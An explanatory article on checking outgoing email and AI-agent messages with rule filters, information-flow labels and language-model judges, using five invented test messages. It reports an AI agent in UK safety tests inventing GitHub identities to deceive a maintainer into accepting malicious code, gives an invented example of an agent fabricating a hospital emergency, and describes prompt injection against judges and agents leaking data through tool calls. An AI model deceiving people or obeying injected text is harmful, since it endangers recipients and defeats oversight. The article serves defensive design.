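# Checking outgoing messages with a second language model or with rule-based filters

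## What an outgoing-message check has to decide

An outgoing-message check is software that reads a drafted message before it leaves an organisation and decides whether it may be sent. Companies have long run such checks on their employees' email, largely to stop card numbers and customer records from leaking. They must now also check drafts by AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read a mailbox, look things up and send messages on someone's behalf. Below, *writer* means the person or AI model that drafted the message.

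Checks on outgoing messages come in two kinds. A *rule filter* applies fixed conditions, such as a pattern that matches account numbers, a list of banned words or a label on an attached file, and always gives the same result for the same input. A *judge* is a second language model that reads and scores the draft but writes none of it. Whether a judge is worth having depends on what a rule filter misses, and finding that out requires first defining a bad message.

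### Where the check sits

After checking a draft, the software sends it, holds it for a reviewer, returns it to the writer for changes, or blocks it. Gmail's version is called data loss prevention (DLP). Google's *About DLP for Gmail* explains that it applies an administrator's rules when the user clicks Send. Depending on the rule, Gmail may block the message, show a warning that the user can override, or quarantine the message until an administrator releases or rejects it. An "audit only" rule lets the message go and records the event. If the user edits the message and tries to send it again, Gmail rescans it.

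Holding a message creates work for whoever has to review it. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, can forward a message to a moderator for approval. If the moderator doesn't respond within two days, the request expires and the sender gets a notice, according to Microsoft's *Use mail flow rules for message approval scenarios in Exchange Online*.

When the writer is an AI agent, it must also be unable to bypass the check. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) describes a wrapper around the agent's send function. The wrapper captures the recipient, subject and body, and lets through only the exact draft that passed the check. If the agent tries to send different text, the wrapper inspects that too. A draft that fails goes back for a limited number of repairs, and if no version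 passes, nothing is sent.

A much smaller design, AgentNeo's *Agent Audit Gate*, holds an agent's automatic WhatsApp replies to strangers until a second AI agent has reviewed them. AgentNeo offers it as a reference implementation, not a hardened product, and acknowledges that if the plugin goes down on a line that answers anyone, automatic replies resume without review. Anyone who installs such a check has to decide beforehand whether a failure should block messages or let them through unreviewed.

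The last step before sending matters mostly because little can be done afterwards. Outlook has a recall button, but according to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email*, it works only if the sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient has not yet opened the message. It therefore can't recall mail sent to an outsider. The "undo send" option in Outlook.com delays the message by up to 30 seconds, so it can't retrieve one that has already gone out.

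An organisation also can't solve the problem earlier by restricting what the writer may read, because an agent that drafts a project update needs the project files, and a payroll clerk needs bank details. Cai and colleagues point out that authorising an agent to see something does not authorise the recipient to receive it.

Text can also reach outsiders through invitations from a shared calendar or posts on a public forum. Even within Google's products, the same rule can have different effects. A rule set to "warn" lets a Gmail user on the web choose whether to send a message, blocks the same message if it comes from a third-party email app, and lets a Calendar invitation go out but logs it.

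AI agents can also send information out through a *tool call*, a structured request to an outside program with values filled in by the agent. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many interfaces show the user only the agent's final reply, so the user may never see which values were sent. In the paper's test, which used invented profiles and material that pushed the models to over-share, the models copied protected details such as age or income into the request in 60 of 120 sessions. The researchers captured the requests locally, so the details never reached an outside service. A check that reads only email would have missed these requests.

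### Three ways for a message to be bad

*Improper disclosure* means that a message gives its recipient information they should not get from this sender. A message can do this without copying a document or stating an exact figure. Cai and colleagues count both close paraphrases and wording from which the recipient could strongly infer the private fact as leaks.

*Harmful tone* concerns how the message treats its reader. A reply can be contemptuous or threatening even when all its facts are correct and the reader is entitled to know them.

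*Social engineering* means getting people to disclose or do something by deceiving or pressuring them. It usually relies on a *pretext*, a false story or identity. The writer of an outgoing message may be a victim about to send something to an impostor, or may be the one doing the deceiving.

ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports on an IBM study of 602 organisations that had suffered breaches. IBM found that attackers used social engineering, such as posing as help-desk staff, in 13% of attacks, at an average cost of $5.23 million. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts social engineering at 17% of breaches and miscellaneous errors at 8%. These figures don't show how many of those breaches depended on an outgoing message that a check could have stopped.

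The second case, where the writer deceives, used to require a dishonest employee. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on models with open internet access, and one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* describes how the agent made up several identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To win over the project's real maintainer, the agent used one false account to vouch for the code and another to thank the first for its independent review. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

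Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But the models ran without the safeguards of the commercial versions, and only ten of the 122 test runs showed problematic behaviour. SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* also quotes the institute as urging caution, because its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour. The incident is good evidence that an AI writer can produce such messages unprompted, but not of how often an ordinary office agent would.

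### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, proposed a theory of what makes a disclosure improper in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of its setting, such as medicine, banking or friendship, and improper if it breaks them. The goal is to follow these norms, not to keep information secret. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she observes that tax offices learn people's earnings and landlords learn about their tenants' finances without any sacrifice of privacy, because these disclosures follow the norms of their settings.

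The theory describes every disclosure by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information concerns
- the type of information
- the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information passes, for instance with the subject's consent, in confidence, or because a law requires it

According to *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), Barth and colleagues formalized this in 2006. The list stays the same when an AI assistant drafts the message. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the user as the sender and the assistant as acting on the user's behalf.

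Suppose that Martin is having chemotherapy and has asked his manager to arrange sick leave. She can properly write to the personnel officer, "Martin is having chemotherapy and will be away until March." Sending the same sentence to a client would be improper, although the sender, the subject and the type of information are the same. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, give a parallel case, in which an insurance agent may receive policy details for a claim but should not receive what the patient meant for the physician. Researchers now build tests around this contrast. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) takes one coworker's chronic illness and varies only who asks about it, from a consulting specialist to a journalist. *Capable but Careless* (2026) calls the failure recipient misalignment.

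Das and Fioretto write the norm as a function, which shows what a search for sensitive text leaves out. Let *a* be an attribute of a person, such as a diagnosis, and ρ the role of the recipient. Then

ψ(*a*, ρ) = 1 if disclosing *a* to someone in role ρ is appropriate, and 0 otherwise.

A pattern for sensitive strings checks only *a*, but even *a* and ρ together are not enough for general use. If Martin has asked his manager to explain his absence to the client, her message becomes proper, though neither *a* nor ρ has changed. The transmission principle has changed, and the message need not mention it. Nissenbaum therefore wants all five parameters specified, and calls a description ambiguous if it lacks one. She allows shortcuts in narrow settings. Hospital software, for example, can usually assume that the subject is the patient, but few assumptions are as safe for general office mail.

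Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes the theory, grants that it has become a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. But norms in Nissenbaum's sense may be unwritten and may differ between cultures, so whoever sets up a message check has to write them down as a policy or trust the judge to know them. She also built the theory for personal information. An unannounced merger has no data subject, so applying the five parameters to trade secrets is an analogy, though a fairly natural one. She now thinks the theory may need a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information, which would matter to an office that sends bank details to a payroll company.

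### Five messages

Five invented messages will serve as test cases from here on.

- **A.** To the company's payroll provider: "Please pay Karen Doyle's salary into her new account from this month. The number is 30718824."
- **B.** To a client: "Martin can't make Thursday's call, he's away for chemotherapy. I'll stand in for him."
- **C.** To a customer who has asked the same thing twice: "The answer is in my last email. I'd suggest reading it this time, slowly, perhaps with a colleague on hand to help."
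- **D.** To an outside address, whose owner claims to be the new finance director: "Welcome to the company! Here's the full customer list you asked for."
- **E.** To a volunteer who maintains a free software project: "I run security for a group of hospitals. Unless you approve this change by six tonight, we'll have to shut down patient systems." The writer, an AI agent, has made up both the hospitals and the deadline.

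Only message A is acceptable, but a simple filter with a pattern for account numbers and a list of banned words would stop A and let the other four through. Rule filters do better on real mail, since plenty of leaks do contain a card number or a confidentiality label.

The messages also differ in what a check needs to know. For C, the text is nearly enough. For A and B, the check also needs the recipient's role, and for B it needs Martin's wishes as well. In D, the stated role is false. A real finance director may well be entitled to the customer list, so a judge that believes the claim could apply contextual integrity correctly and still approve the message. E discloses nothing true about anybody, and to see what is wrong with it, a check needs to know who the writer really is. A wrapper that captures only the recipient, subject and body does not supply that information.

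### Counting the errors

A check can err in two directions, and a single accuracy figure hides which. Take 10,000 outgoing messages, of which 100 are bad, and an imaginary check with these results:

| | Bad messages | Acceptable messages | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outgoing messages that are bad before any check, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of bad messages that the check flags, 90 in 100, or 90%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of bad messages that the check misses, 10 in 100, or 10%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable messages that the check flags, 198 in 9,900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are bad, 90 in 288, or about 31%.

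If one message in a hundred is bad, a check that catches nine in ten bad messages and wrongly flags only one in fifty acceptable ones will still flag more harmless messages than bad ones. More than two thirds of the flagged messages will be harmless, because acceptable messages outnumber bad ones 99 to 1. Readers cannot tell from a published recall figure how much work a check would make unless they also know the false-positive rate and the base rate.

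To calculate any of these figures, somebody must first label each message as bad or acceptable. This is easy for a card number in a public post. The label for message B depends on what Martin agreed to. Two sensible managers might disagree about a milder version of C, and the measured error rates would then depend partly on whose labels the tester used.

A judge usually returns a score, and the organisation picks a *threshold*, the score at or above which the software holds or blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more bad messages but also stops more acceptable ones. If the score is meant to be the probability that a message is bad, the judge's *calibration* also matters. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the messages it scores at 20% are bad.

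## How rule-based filters work and what they miss

The simple filter that stopped message A and let the other four through used only a number pattern and a word list. Filters in practice usually add several other kinds of check.

### The parts of a filter

Most rule filters start with *regular expressions*, short formulas that describe the shape of a piece of text. In `\b\d{8}\b`, `\d{8}` stands for eight digits in a row, and each `\b` stands for a word boundary, such as the point where a digit meets a space or a full stop. The expression matches Karen Doyle's account number in message A, 30718824. It also matches 20261007, a date written without hyphens, and it misses the account number if the writer types 3071 8824.

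Small details in an expression can cause failures its author didn't foresee. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested scanners that search program code for passwords and access keys. One of them, Mishra's own, recognised at least 99.76% of keys in ten ordinary settings, such as inside quotation marks or in a web address. But five of its rules covered keys that can end in a hyphen, and it recognised only 52.33% of the keys that did. Those rules required a word boundary after the key, and there is none between a hyphen and a closing quotation mark. The scanner would silently miss about one in 64 keys for SendGrid, an email service.

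Some numbers contain a *checksum*, a digit calculated from the others so that typing errors show up. Payment cards use the Luhn test. Starting from the right, double every second digit, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add everything up. A valid number gives a multiple of 10. Here is the sum for 4532 0151 1283 0366, an invented card number that Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, uses as test data:

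| Digit | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The total is 50, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. The first fifteen digits contribute 44, so 6 is the only final digit that works. Any first fifteen digits have exactly one final digit that works, so a random string has a one in ten chance of passing. If a firm sends out 5,000 sixteen-digit parcel numbers a week, about 500 of them will look like valid card numbers unless the filter also checks the leading digits, which identify the card's issuer. Jathanna gives the same pass rate, roughly 10%, for the checksum on American bank routing numbers.

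Many sensitive numbers have no checksum, so a filter may require a related keyword nearby. Jathanna's software treats a string as a driving-licence number only if a phrase such as "driver's license" appears within 60 characters. But Weaver, Shen and Johnson point out in *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis* that keyword lists are often incomplete, people misspell words, and many real account numbers have no keyword near them. They write for Cloudflare, which sells an AI remedy for this problem, so they have a reason to stress it. Still, message A would disclose just as much without a keyword, for example if it read "Karen's new one is 30718824."

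Word lists catch terms that follow no fixed pattern, such as the code name of an unannounced merger. Companies also use them to catch rude language.

A filter can also compare a draft with a database of actual secrets, such as every customer's account number. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, used *exact matching* of this kind to help strip personal details from 100 invented CVs before a language model read them. Their software had each applicant's name and searched the CV for the full name and each part of it, ignoring capitals. It found the applicant's name every time, but it couldn't find referees this way because it didn't have their names in advance. Exact matching can also flag harmless text when a value in the database is a common word. For example, a filter searching for a customer called May would hold up messages that mention the month.

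*Document fingerprinting* extends exact matching to whole files. In a common version, the software cuts a protected document into short overlapping runs of words and stores a number calculated from each run. It then does the same to the draft, and if enough of the numbers match, the draft probably copies the document. Renaming the file doesn't change the numbers, but rewording the text does. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method at IBM, which first searches a protected collection for similar passages and then compares the wording to find verbatim or nearly verbatim reuse. The paper reports accuracy for several of OneShield's other detectors but not for this one.

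Companies often add a *named-entity recogniser* to find names that are in no database. This is a model trained on labelled text to mark people, places and organisations. Products commonly run it alongside rules, though it isn't strictly a rule itself, since nobody wrote its conditions down. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines one with patterns and checksums. In the CV test, patterns and exact matching caught 800 of 900 personal details and missed all 100 mentions of a referee's name. With a recogniser added, the software caught all 900. The CVs made this fairly easy because they shared one layout and used only five referees' names. Yashwant and colleagues also had to add a list of words to ignore, because the recogniser mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

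Finally, a rule can use information the mail software has about the recipient and the attachments. It can apply only to outside addresses, exempt a named supplier, or hold any attachment labeled "confidential". *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks between AI agents, tests separately whether a protected value appears and whether the recipient is allowed to have it. DeLuca and colleagues make a similar separation so that a company can apply different privacy laws without rebuilding its detectors.

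### The five messages under a fuller rule set

Suppose that the company applies these rules to all mail for outside addresses:

- Hold any card number that passes the Luhn test, and any eight-digit number within 60 characters of the word "account". Exempt account numbers sent to the payroll provider.
- Hold any message that contains a word from a list of illnesses and treatments.
- Hold any message that contains a word from a list of insults and swear words.
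- Hold any text or attachment that matches the fingerprint of the customer list.

| Message | Right verdict | Verdict of the rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Karen's account number) | Send | Send | The payroll provider is exempt |
| B (Martin's chemotherapy) | Hold | Hold | "Chemotherapy" is on the list |
| C (sarcastic reply) | Hold | Send | No listed word |
| D (customer list) | Hold | Hold | The fingerprint matches |
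| E (invented emergency) | Hold | Send | No rule applies |

This is much better than the simple filter, which scored zero out of five. The exemption for the payroll provider fixes A, but it would also let through an account number from a fraudster who had posed as Karen.

The rule's verdict on B is correct partly by luck. The rule would hold the same message even if Martin had asked his manager to tell the client. It would also let through "Martin is back on the drip on Thursday," because no list of treatments will cover every way of saying that someone is ill.

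The rules do well on D because they don't depend on the recipient's story. They hold the customer list for review whether or not the stranger is really the finance director, so a real director writing from a private address would also have to wait.

C and E would be hard to catch with more rules. C is sarcastic but contains only polite words. A rule against "unless" and "by six tonight" would stop E, but it would also stop a lot of ordinary mail about deadlines.

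### Measured precision and recall

Patterns usually identify text with a distinctive format correctly, but they miss most of the rest. Jathanna tested patterns alone on 1,060 queries that a language model had written to include invented personal details. Precision was 98.06% but recall was only 48.73%, mainly because the names of people, places and organisations have no fixed format.

Results also differ widely between types of detail. Jathanna's figures for Presidio, which served as the comparison for a competing tool, include these:

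| Type of detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Email address | 99.58% | 100.00% |
| US Social Security number | 98.36% | 100.00% |
| Phone number | 80.49% | 61.40% |
| Date of birth | 50.78% | 100.00% |
| US driving licence | 35.00% | 87.50% |

Presidio catches every date of birth because it flags dates in general. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) shows the same pattern on two other datasets, where Presidio's recall for dates and times was 100% but its precision was 13%. Its precision and recall were both perfect for email addresses and between 52% and 62% for locations.

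Precision depends heavily on what else is in the text. On transcripts of maths tutoring, which are full of harmless numbers, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports a precision of 23% to 25% and a recall of 75% to 78% for Presidio. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes running two sets of detectors over the Pile, a large text collection for training language models, and then checking a sample of 1,750 detections by hand. For phone numbers, one set had a precision of almost zero and the other averaged 30%.

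Recall falls when the writer gives only part of a detail. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of the details written out in full, but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. In the most sensitive categories, including health and religion, it found 7% of the details, while the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%.

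The test was hard for Presidio because it covered 51 types of detail. Vats and colleagues also acknowledge that synthetic text may mention religion or illness more plainly than real text does, which would help the language model. It is still believable that the language model did better, since a fixed pattern has little to match in a sentence about someone's faith. *AgentLeak* (2026) reports that fixed detectors also miss most leaks by AI agents, with a recall of 18%.

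Pattern matching should work better for credentials, because many services issue keys in a fixed format. In *IssueGuard*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used scanners on bug reports from GitHub. TruffleHog had a precision of 55.39% and a recall of 93.94%, and Gitleaks had 49.10% and 90.20%. Roughly half of their alarms were false, often because the scanners flagged placeholders and dummy keys. A plain collection of 761 regular expressions had a precision of only 6.80%.

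The recall figures in that test are probably too high. The researchers had used the same 761 expressions to find candidates for their test set, so it contained no secrets that all those expressions would miss. For *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) instead had a language model and a human analyst search one organisation's live web applications, where they found 194 credentials. The best scanner that only read the code as served recalled 36.6% of them. Some keys were encrypted in the code and became readable only when the application ran. Gorijala had built the top-scoring tool, which inspects running applications, so this comparison isn't neutral either.

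Mishra ran three scanners on the same keys but declined to rank them, because the comparison covered only ten types of key and no difference in recall was statistically significant. The order of the scanners by false alarms also reversed between the constructed test and real code. A company therefore can't expect a precision figure from a test on CVs or program code to hold for its own mail.

Companies' claims about products they sell deserve even more caution. Weaver and colleagues say Cloudflare's AI addition leads to a "significant reduction in false positives over time". They base this on experiments with traffic from the company's own employees and give no error rates.

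### What fixed rules do well

A rule filter gives the same verdict on the same message every time, so its faults are easier to find and repair. In ten repeated runs, two of Mishra's rules missed every key that ended in a hyphen. Mishra traced the problem to the final `\b` and replaced it, which restored full detection without adding false alarms on real code. An earlier repair had looked just as sensible, but rerunning the same tests showed that it broke two rules in a case they had previously handled.

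A reviewer can also check why a rule held a message. If the software holds message B because it contains the word "chemotherapy", the manager can see which word triggered the hold, and the company can decide whether that word belongs on the list.

Pattern rules and exact matching take almost no time to run. In the CV test, they took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per document. Presidio took 37.59 milliseconds, and the researchers' benchmark for a language model call was 9,120 milliseconds. These timings don't include the work of writing and maintaining the rules.

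Rule-based filters also aren't vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which means planting text such as "this message has already been approved" in the hope that a language model will act on it. A regular expression only matches patterns of characters, so it can't follow instructions hidden in a message. An attacker who knows the rules can still evade them, for instance by spelling out an account number in words.

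### Labels that travel with the data

Critics of rule filters say that rules can't see context. That is largely true of rules that read the draft, but a rule can instead act on a record of where the information came from and who may have it. This method is known as *information-flow control*. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* sets it out for AI agents in three steps:

1. **Label the data.** Everything that the agent reads gets a label, which may list the people allowed to read it. For an email, those are the sender and the recipients.
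2. **Pass the labels on.** If the agent produces something from several sources, only people who may read all of them may read the result.
3. **Check before acting.** Before the agent sends a message, the software compares the recipients with the label. If one of them isn't on it, the software can block the message or ask a person to decide.

Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't entitled to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

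{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

where ∩ picks out the people who are in both sets. Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't reply to him without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go. The check never looks at the wording, so paraphrasing the sales figures makes no difference.

A second label records whether the data can be trusted. Anything influenced by an untrusted source is also labelled untrusted. A policy can then bar an agent that has read both untrusted and private material from posting publicly. This rule holds even if a prompt injection has deceived the agent, because the software enforcing it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement.

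Labels can also deal with message B if an AI agent writes it from Martin's email. That email's label lists only Martin, his manager and the personnel officer as permitted readers, which excludes the client. If Martin agrees to tell the client, somebody can add the client to the label, which then records consent that the message text doesn't mention. At least for disclosures, labels are a good answer to the objection that rules can't take context into account.

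But somebody has to do the labelling. For each new tool that an agent uses, Microsoft's experimental system needs a description of the tool's output, a function that passes labels from input to output, and a policy, which can be a built-in one. Some defaults take less work, such as assuming that everything sent to a tool may affect everything it returns, but such cautious assumptions block more messages.

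Over-blocking can occur even with correct labels. Suppose that an agent working for the personnel officer drafts message A from an email in which Karen gave her new account number. Only Karen and the officer may read that email, so the software holds the draft until somebody adds the payroll provider to the label. Now suppose that the agent has also read Martin's email about sick leave. The label on its next draft is

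{Karen, officer, payroll provider} ∩ {Martin, manager, officer} = {officer}.

The software holds message A again, although the message contains nothing about Martin. The label depends on everything the agent has read, even what it did not use, so an agent that works through a full inbox may soon need approval to write to anybody. Microsoft suggests labelling parts of a document separately and keeping sensitive parts out of the main agent's view. It says its earlier research showed how labels can reduce the need for human approval, but it does not report how often acceptable messages are blocked.

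Labels also work poorly when a person writes the message. Software can record everything an AI agent reads, but if Martin's manager remembers why he is away and types message B herself, there is no label to pass on. Messages C and E disclose nothing confidential, so a check on who may read their sources would let both through.

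## How a language model is set up to score a message

A judge can catch messages C and E, which rules and labels let through, only if somebody tells it what to look for and gives it the facts it needs. Both go into the *prompt*, the text that a language model reads before it answers, in this case with a verdict on the draft.

### What the judge receives

The text of message B isn't enough for a verdict on it. A useful prompt contains at least four things:

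- the draft, with its subject line and attachments
- the recipient's name and role, preferably from the company's own records
- the thread, meaning the earlier messages that the draft answers
- the policy, meaning the company's written rules on what may go to whom

AgentNeo's WhatsApp plugin contacts its reviewing agent only after the drafting agent has written a reply, so the reviewer gets both a stranger's message and the proposed reply. The reviewer also has information that the drafting agent lacks, such as the boundaries between projects and what counts as a leak.

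Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, use a more structured prompt. Their judge checks items of information that pass between AI agents, not finished emails, and the prompt sets out the five contextual integrity parameters one by one. It also lists what the recipient has already received, because two harmless facts can be revealing in combination. If a client knows that Martin spends every Thursday at a certain clinic, a later message that mentions what the clinic treats would give away his illness. But under the instructions, earlier disclosures don't authorise new ones, so having already heard about the chemotherapy doesn't entitle a client to hear more.

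OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to classify text under whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing the policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the policy, and short examples of borderline cases. It warns against words such as "usually". It also says that the policy should state which rule takes priority when rules conflict and send ambiguous cases to a person.

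The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but OpenAI's early testing suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, work best. Most companies' confidentiality rules are longer than that, so someone will have to condense them.

### A rubric for three risks

A *rubric* tells the judge what each score means. Here is a short invented one with a separate score for each risk:

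| Score | Disclosure | Tone | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recipient may have everything in the draft | Polite or neutral | No deception or undue pressure, and no sign of an impostor |
| 3 | The records don't settle whether the recipient may have it | Some readers would take offence | An unverified claim or unusual urgency |
| 5 | The recipient should not have some of it | Insults, mocks or threatens the reader | A false claim used to get something, or compliance with an impostor |

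The instructions would also include: "Use 2 and 4 for cases in between. If the policy requires consent and there is no record of it, assume the person has not consented. Name any rule the draft breaks."

Suppose that the prompt for message B identifies the recipient as a client and includes the client's agenda for Thursday's call. The policy contains a rule, H1: "Employees' health details may leave the company only with their recorded consent." A judge that applied the rubric correctly would return something like this:

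```
disclosure: 5
tone: 1
social engineering: 1
rule broken: H1
reason: The draft tells a client about Martin's chemotherapy,
        and no record shows that he agreed.
```

If the company holds any message with a score of 4 or more, the software will hold this one. The three scores average only 2.3, so a single overall score could easily hide the problem. With Martin's consent on record, the disclosure score should drop to 1.

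The verdict can also help the writer repair the draft. The client needs to know that Martin will miss the call, but not why. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents shared by several coworkers, separates the fact that a task requires from any private detail attached to it. Removing the private detail from message B leaves "Martin can't make Thursday's call. I'll stand in for him." The paper also reports that agents more often pass on inappropriate information when it looks relevant to the task, as Martin's illness does because it explains his absence.

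The judge can score all three risks together or answer a separate question about each. OpenAI found that adding policies to one prompt slightly but meaningfully reduces accuracy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes asking separate questions, using a small safety model, Shieldstral, and the social network Bluesky's policy on harmful posts. The researchers ran the model on each post once for each of ten types of harm, supplying the full policy every time. If no score reached 0.5, they treated the post as safe. Otherwise they gave it the label with the highest score.

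### Yes or no, a score, or an average

The simplest output is yes or no. Software can act on it directly, but a yes doesn't distinguish a clear violation from a borderline one. A company that gets too many false alarms has no threshold to raise, so it can only rewrite its policy.

A score from 1 to 10 lets a company set a threshold, but a finer scale doesn't necessarily produce finer judgements. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. The most likely score from OpenAI's GPT-4o was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. But for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from Meta, such ties fell from 35% to 24%. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that the best range of scores varied with the judge and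 the dataset, so a company would have to test the scale on its own messages.

A third method uses the probabilities behind the score. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the judge is about to write a score *s* from 1 to 5, software can read off the probability *p*(*s*) of each score and take a weighted average:

average score = Σ *s* × *p*(*s*) = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

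Suppose that the probabilities for a draft's disclosure score are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.30. The average is

0.05 + 0.20 + 0.45 + 1.60 + 1.50 = 3.8.

The most likely single score is 4. Another draft might have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05. Its most likely score is also 4, but its average is 2.75. A threshold of 3.5 on the average would hold the first draft and release the second, while a threshold on the most likely score would treat them the same. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same case for averages mathematically.

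Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored each answer separately and gave no reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on the larger dataset from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Those models are now old, and they were judging the quality of answers, not disclosures. But more recently, Liu and colleagues also found that scores based on probabilities usually did better than a single score.

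An average can also hide a judge's uncertainty. If a judge gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 1 and 0.5 to a score of 5, the average is 3, the same as if it were certain of a 3. With a disclosure, such a split may mean that the verdict depends on a fact the judge doesn't have, such as whether Martin agreed. A company could instead set its threshold on the combined probability of a 4 or 5, which is 0.70 for the first draft above and 0.45 for the second.

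Probabilities can make a yes-or-no question more informative as well. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes and divides the sum by the total for yes and no:

*P*(yes) = *q*(yes) / (*q*(yes) + *q*(no))

If the various spellings of "yes" have a total probability of 0.60 and those of "no" have 0.30, the score is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. This can be read as a two-thirds chance that the message is bad only if the scores are well calibrated. The method works only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities, and the paper mentions a commercial service that returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

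The average can be less useful if the model writes out its reasoning before giving a score. With GPT-4o, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning first reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale rescaled to 0–1. Once the judge has argued for a 4, the probabilities give little information about how close it came to a 2. When the judge's scores were averaged, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons.

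OpenAI, by contrast, says in its guide that gpt-oss-safeguard reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale, but gives no figures. Wu and colleagues have their judge return the rules it applied and reason codes from a fixed list, such as "insufficient context", instead of free-form reasoning. A company that wants both a useful average and an explanation could ask for the score before the reason, but the explanation might then not be what produced the score.

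### A general model or a trained classifier

The judge can be a general model that reads a written policy. It can also be a *guard model*, usually a smaller model trained on labelled examples of harmful text.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a general model in this role. In auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approves or blocks the riskier actions of Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, so that the user doesn't have to. The model's prompt is a fixed template with three slots that users can edit: what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. An email check could use the same layout, with the company's own domains in the first slot, rule H1 in the second and the payroll provider in the third.

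Companies use guard models to cut costs, get faster answers and follow policy more strictly, according to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that checks a text for 14 categories of harm and 11 ways of tricking a language model in one pass. Ready-made categories of harm fit threats better than they fit a polite disclosure like message B.

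Some guards can also take a policy as input. The survey gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard, where an administrator can instruct the model to ban all mention of cryptocurrencies without retraining it. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard are newer models built for this.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) compares guards with general models on the same items:

| Model | Acceptable items flagged | Bad items missed |
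|---|---:|---:|
| General models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma raise few false alarms but miss far more harmful content, while WildGuard and Aegis do better than the general models' average on both measures. But the best general model may do much better than that average, and some guards may have been trained on the same benchmarks. The test also concerns harmful content, so it doesn't show which kind of model would handle message B better.

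OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that is closer to a company's problem, because the models had to apply several written policies at once. OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI made by training a general model to read policies, scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for the original model.

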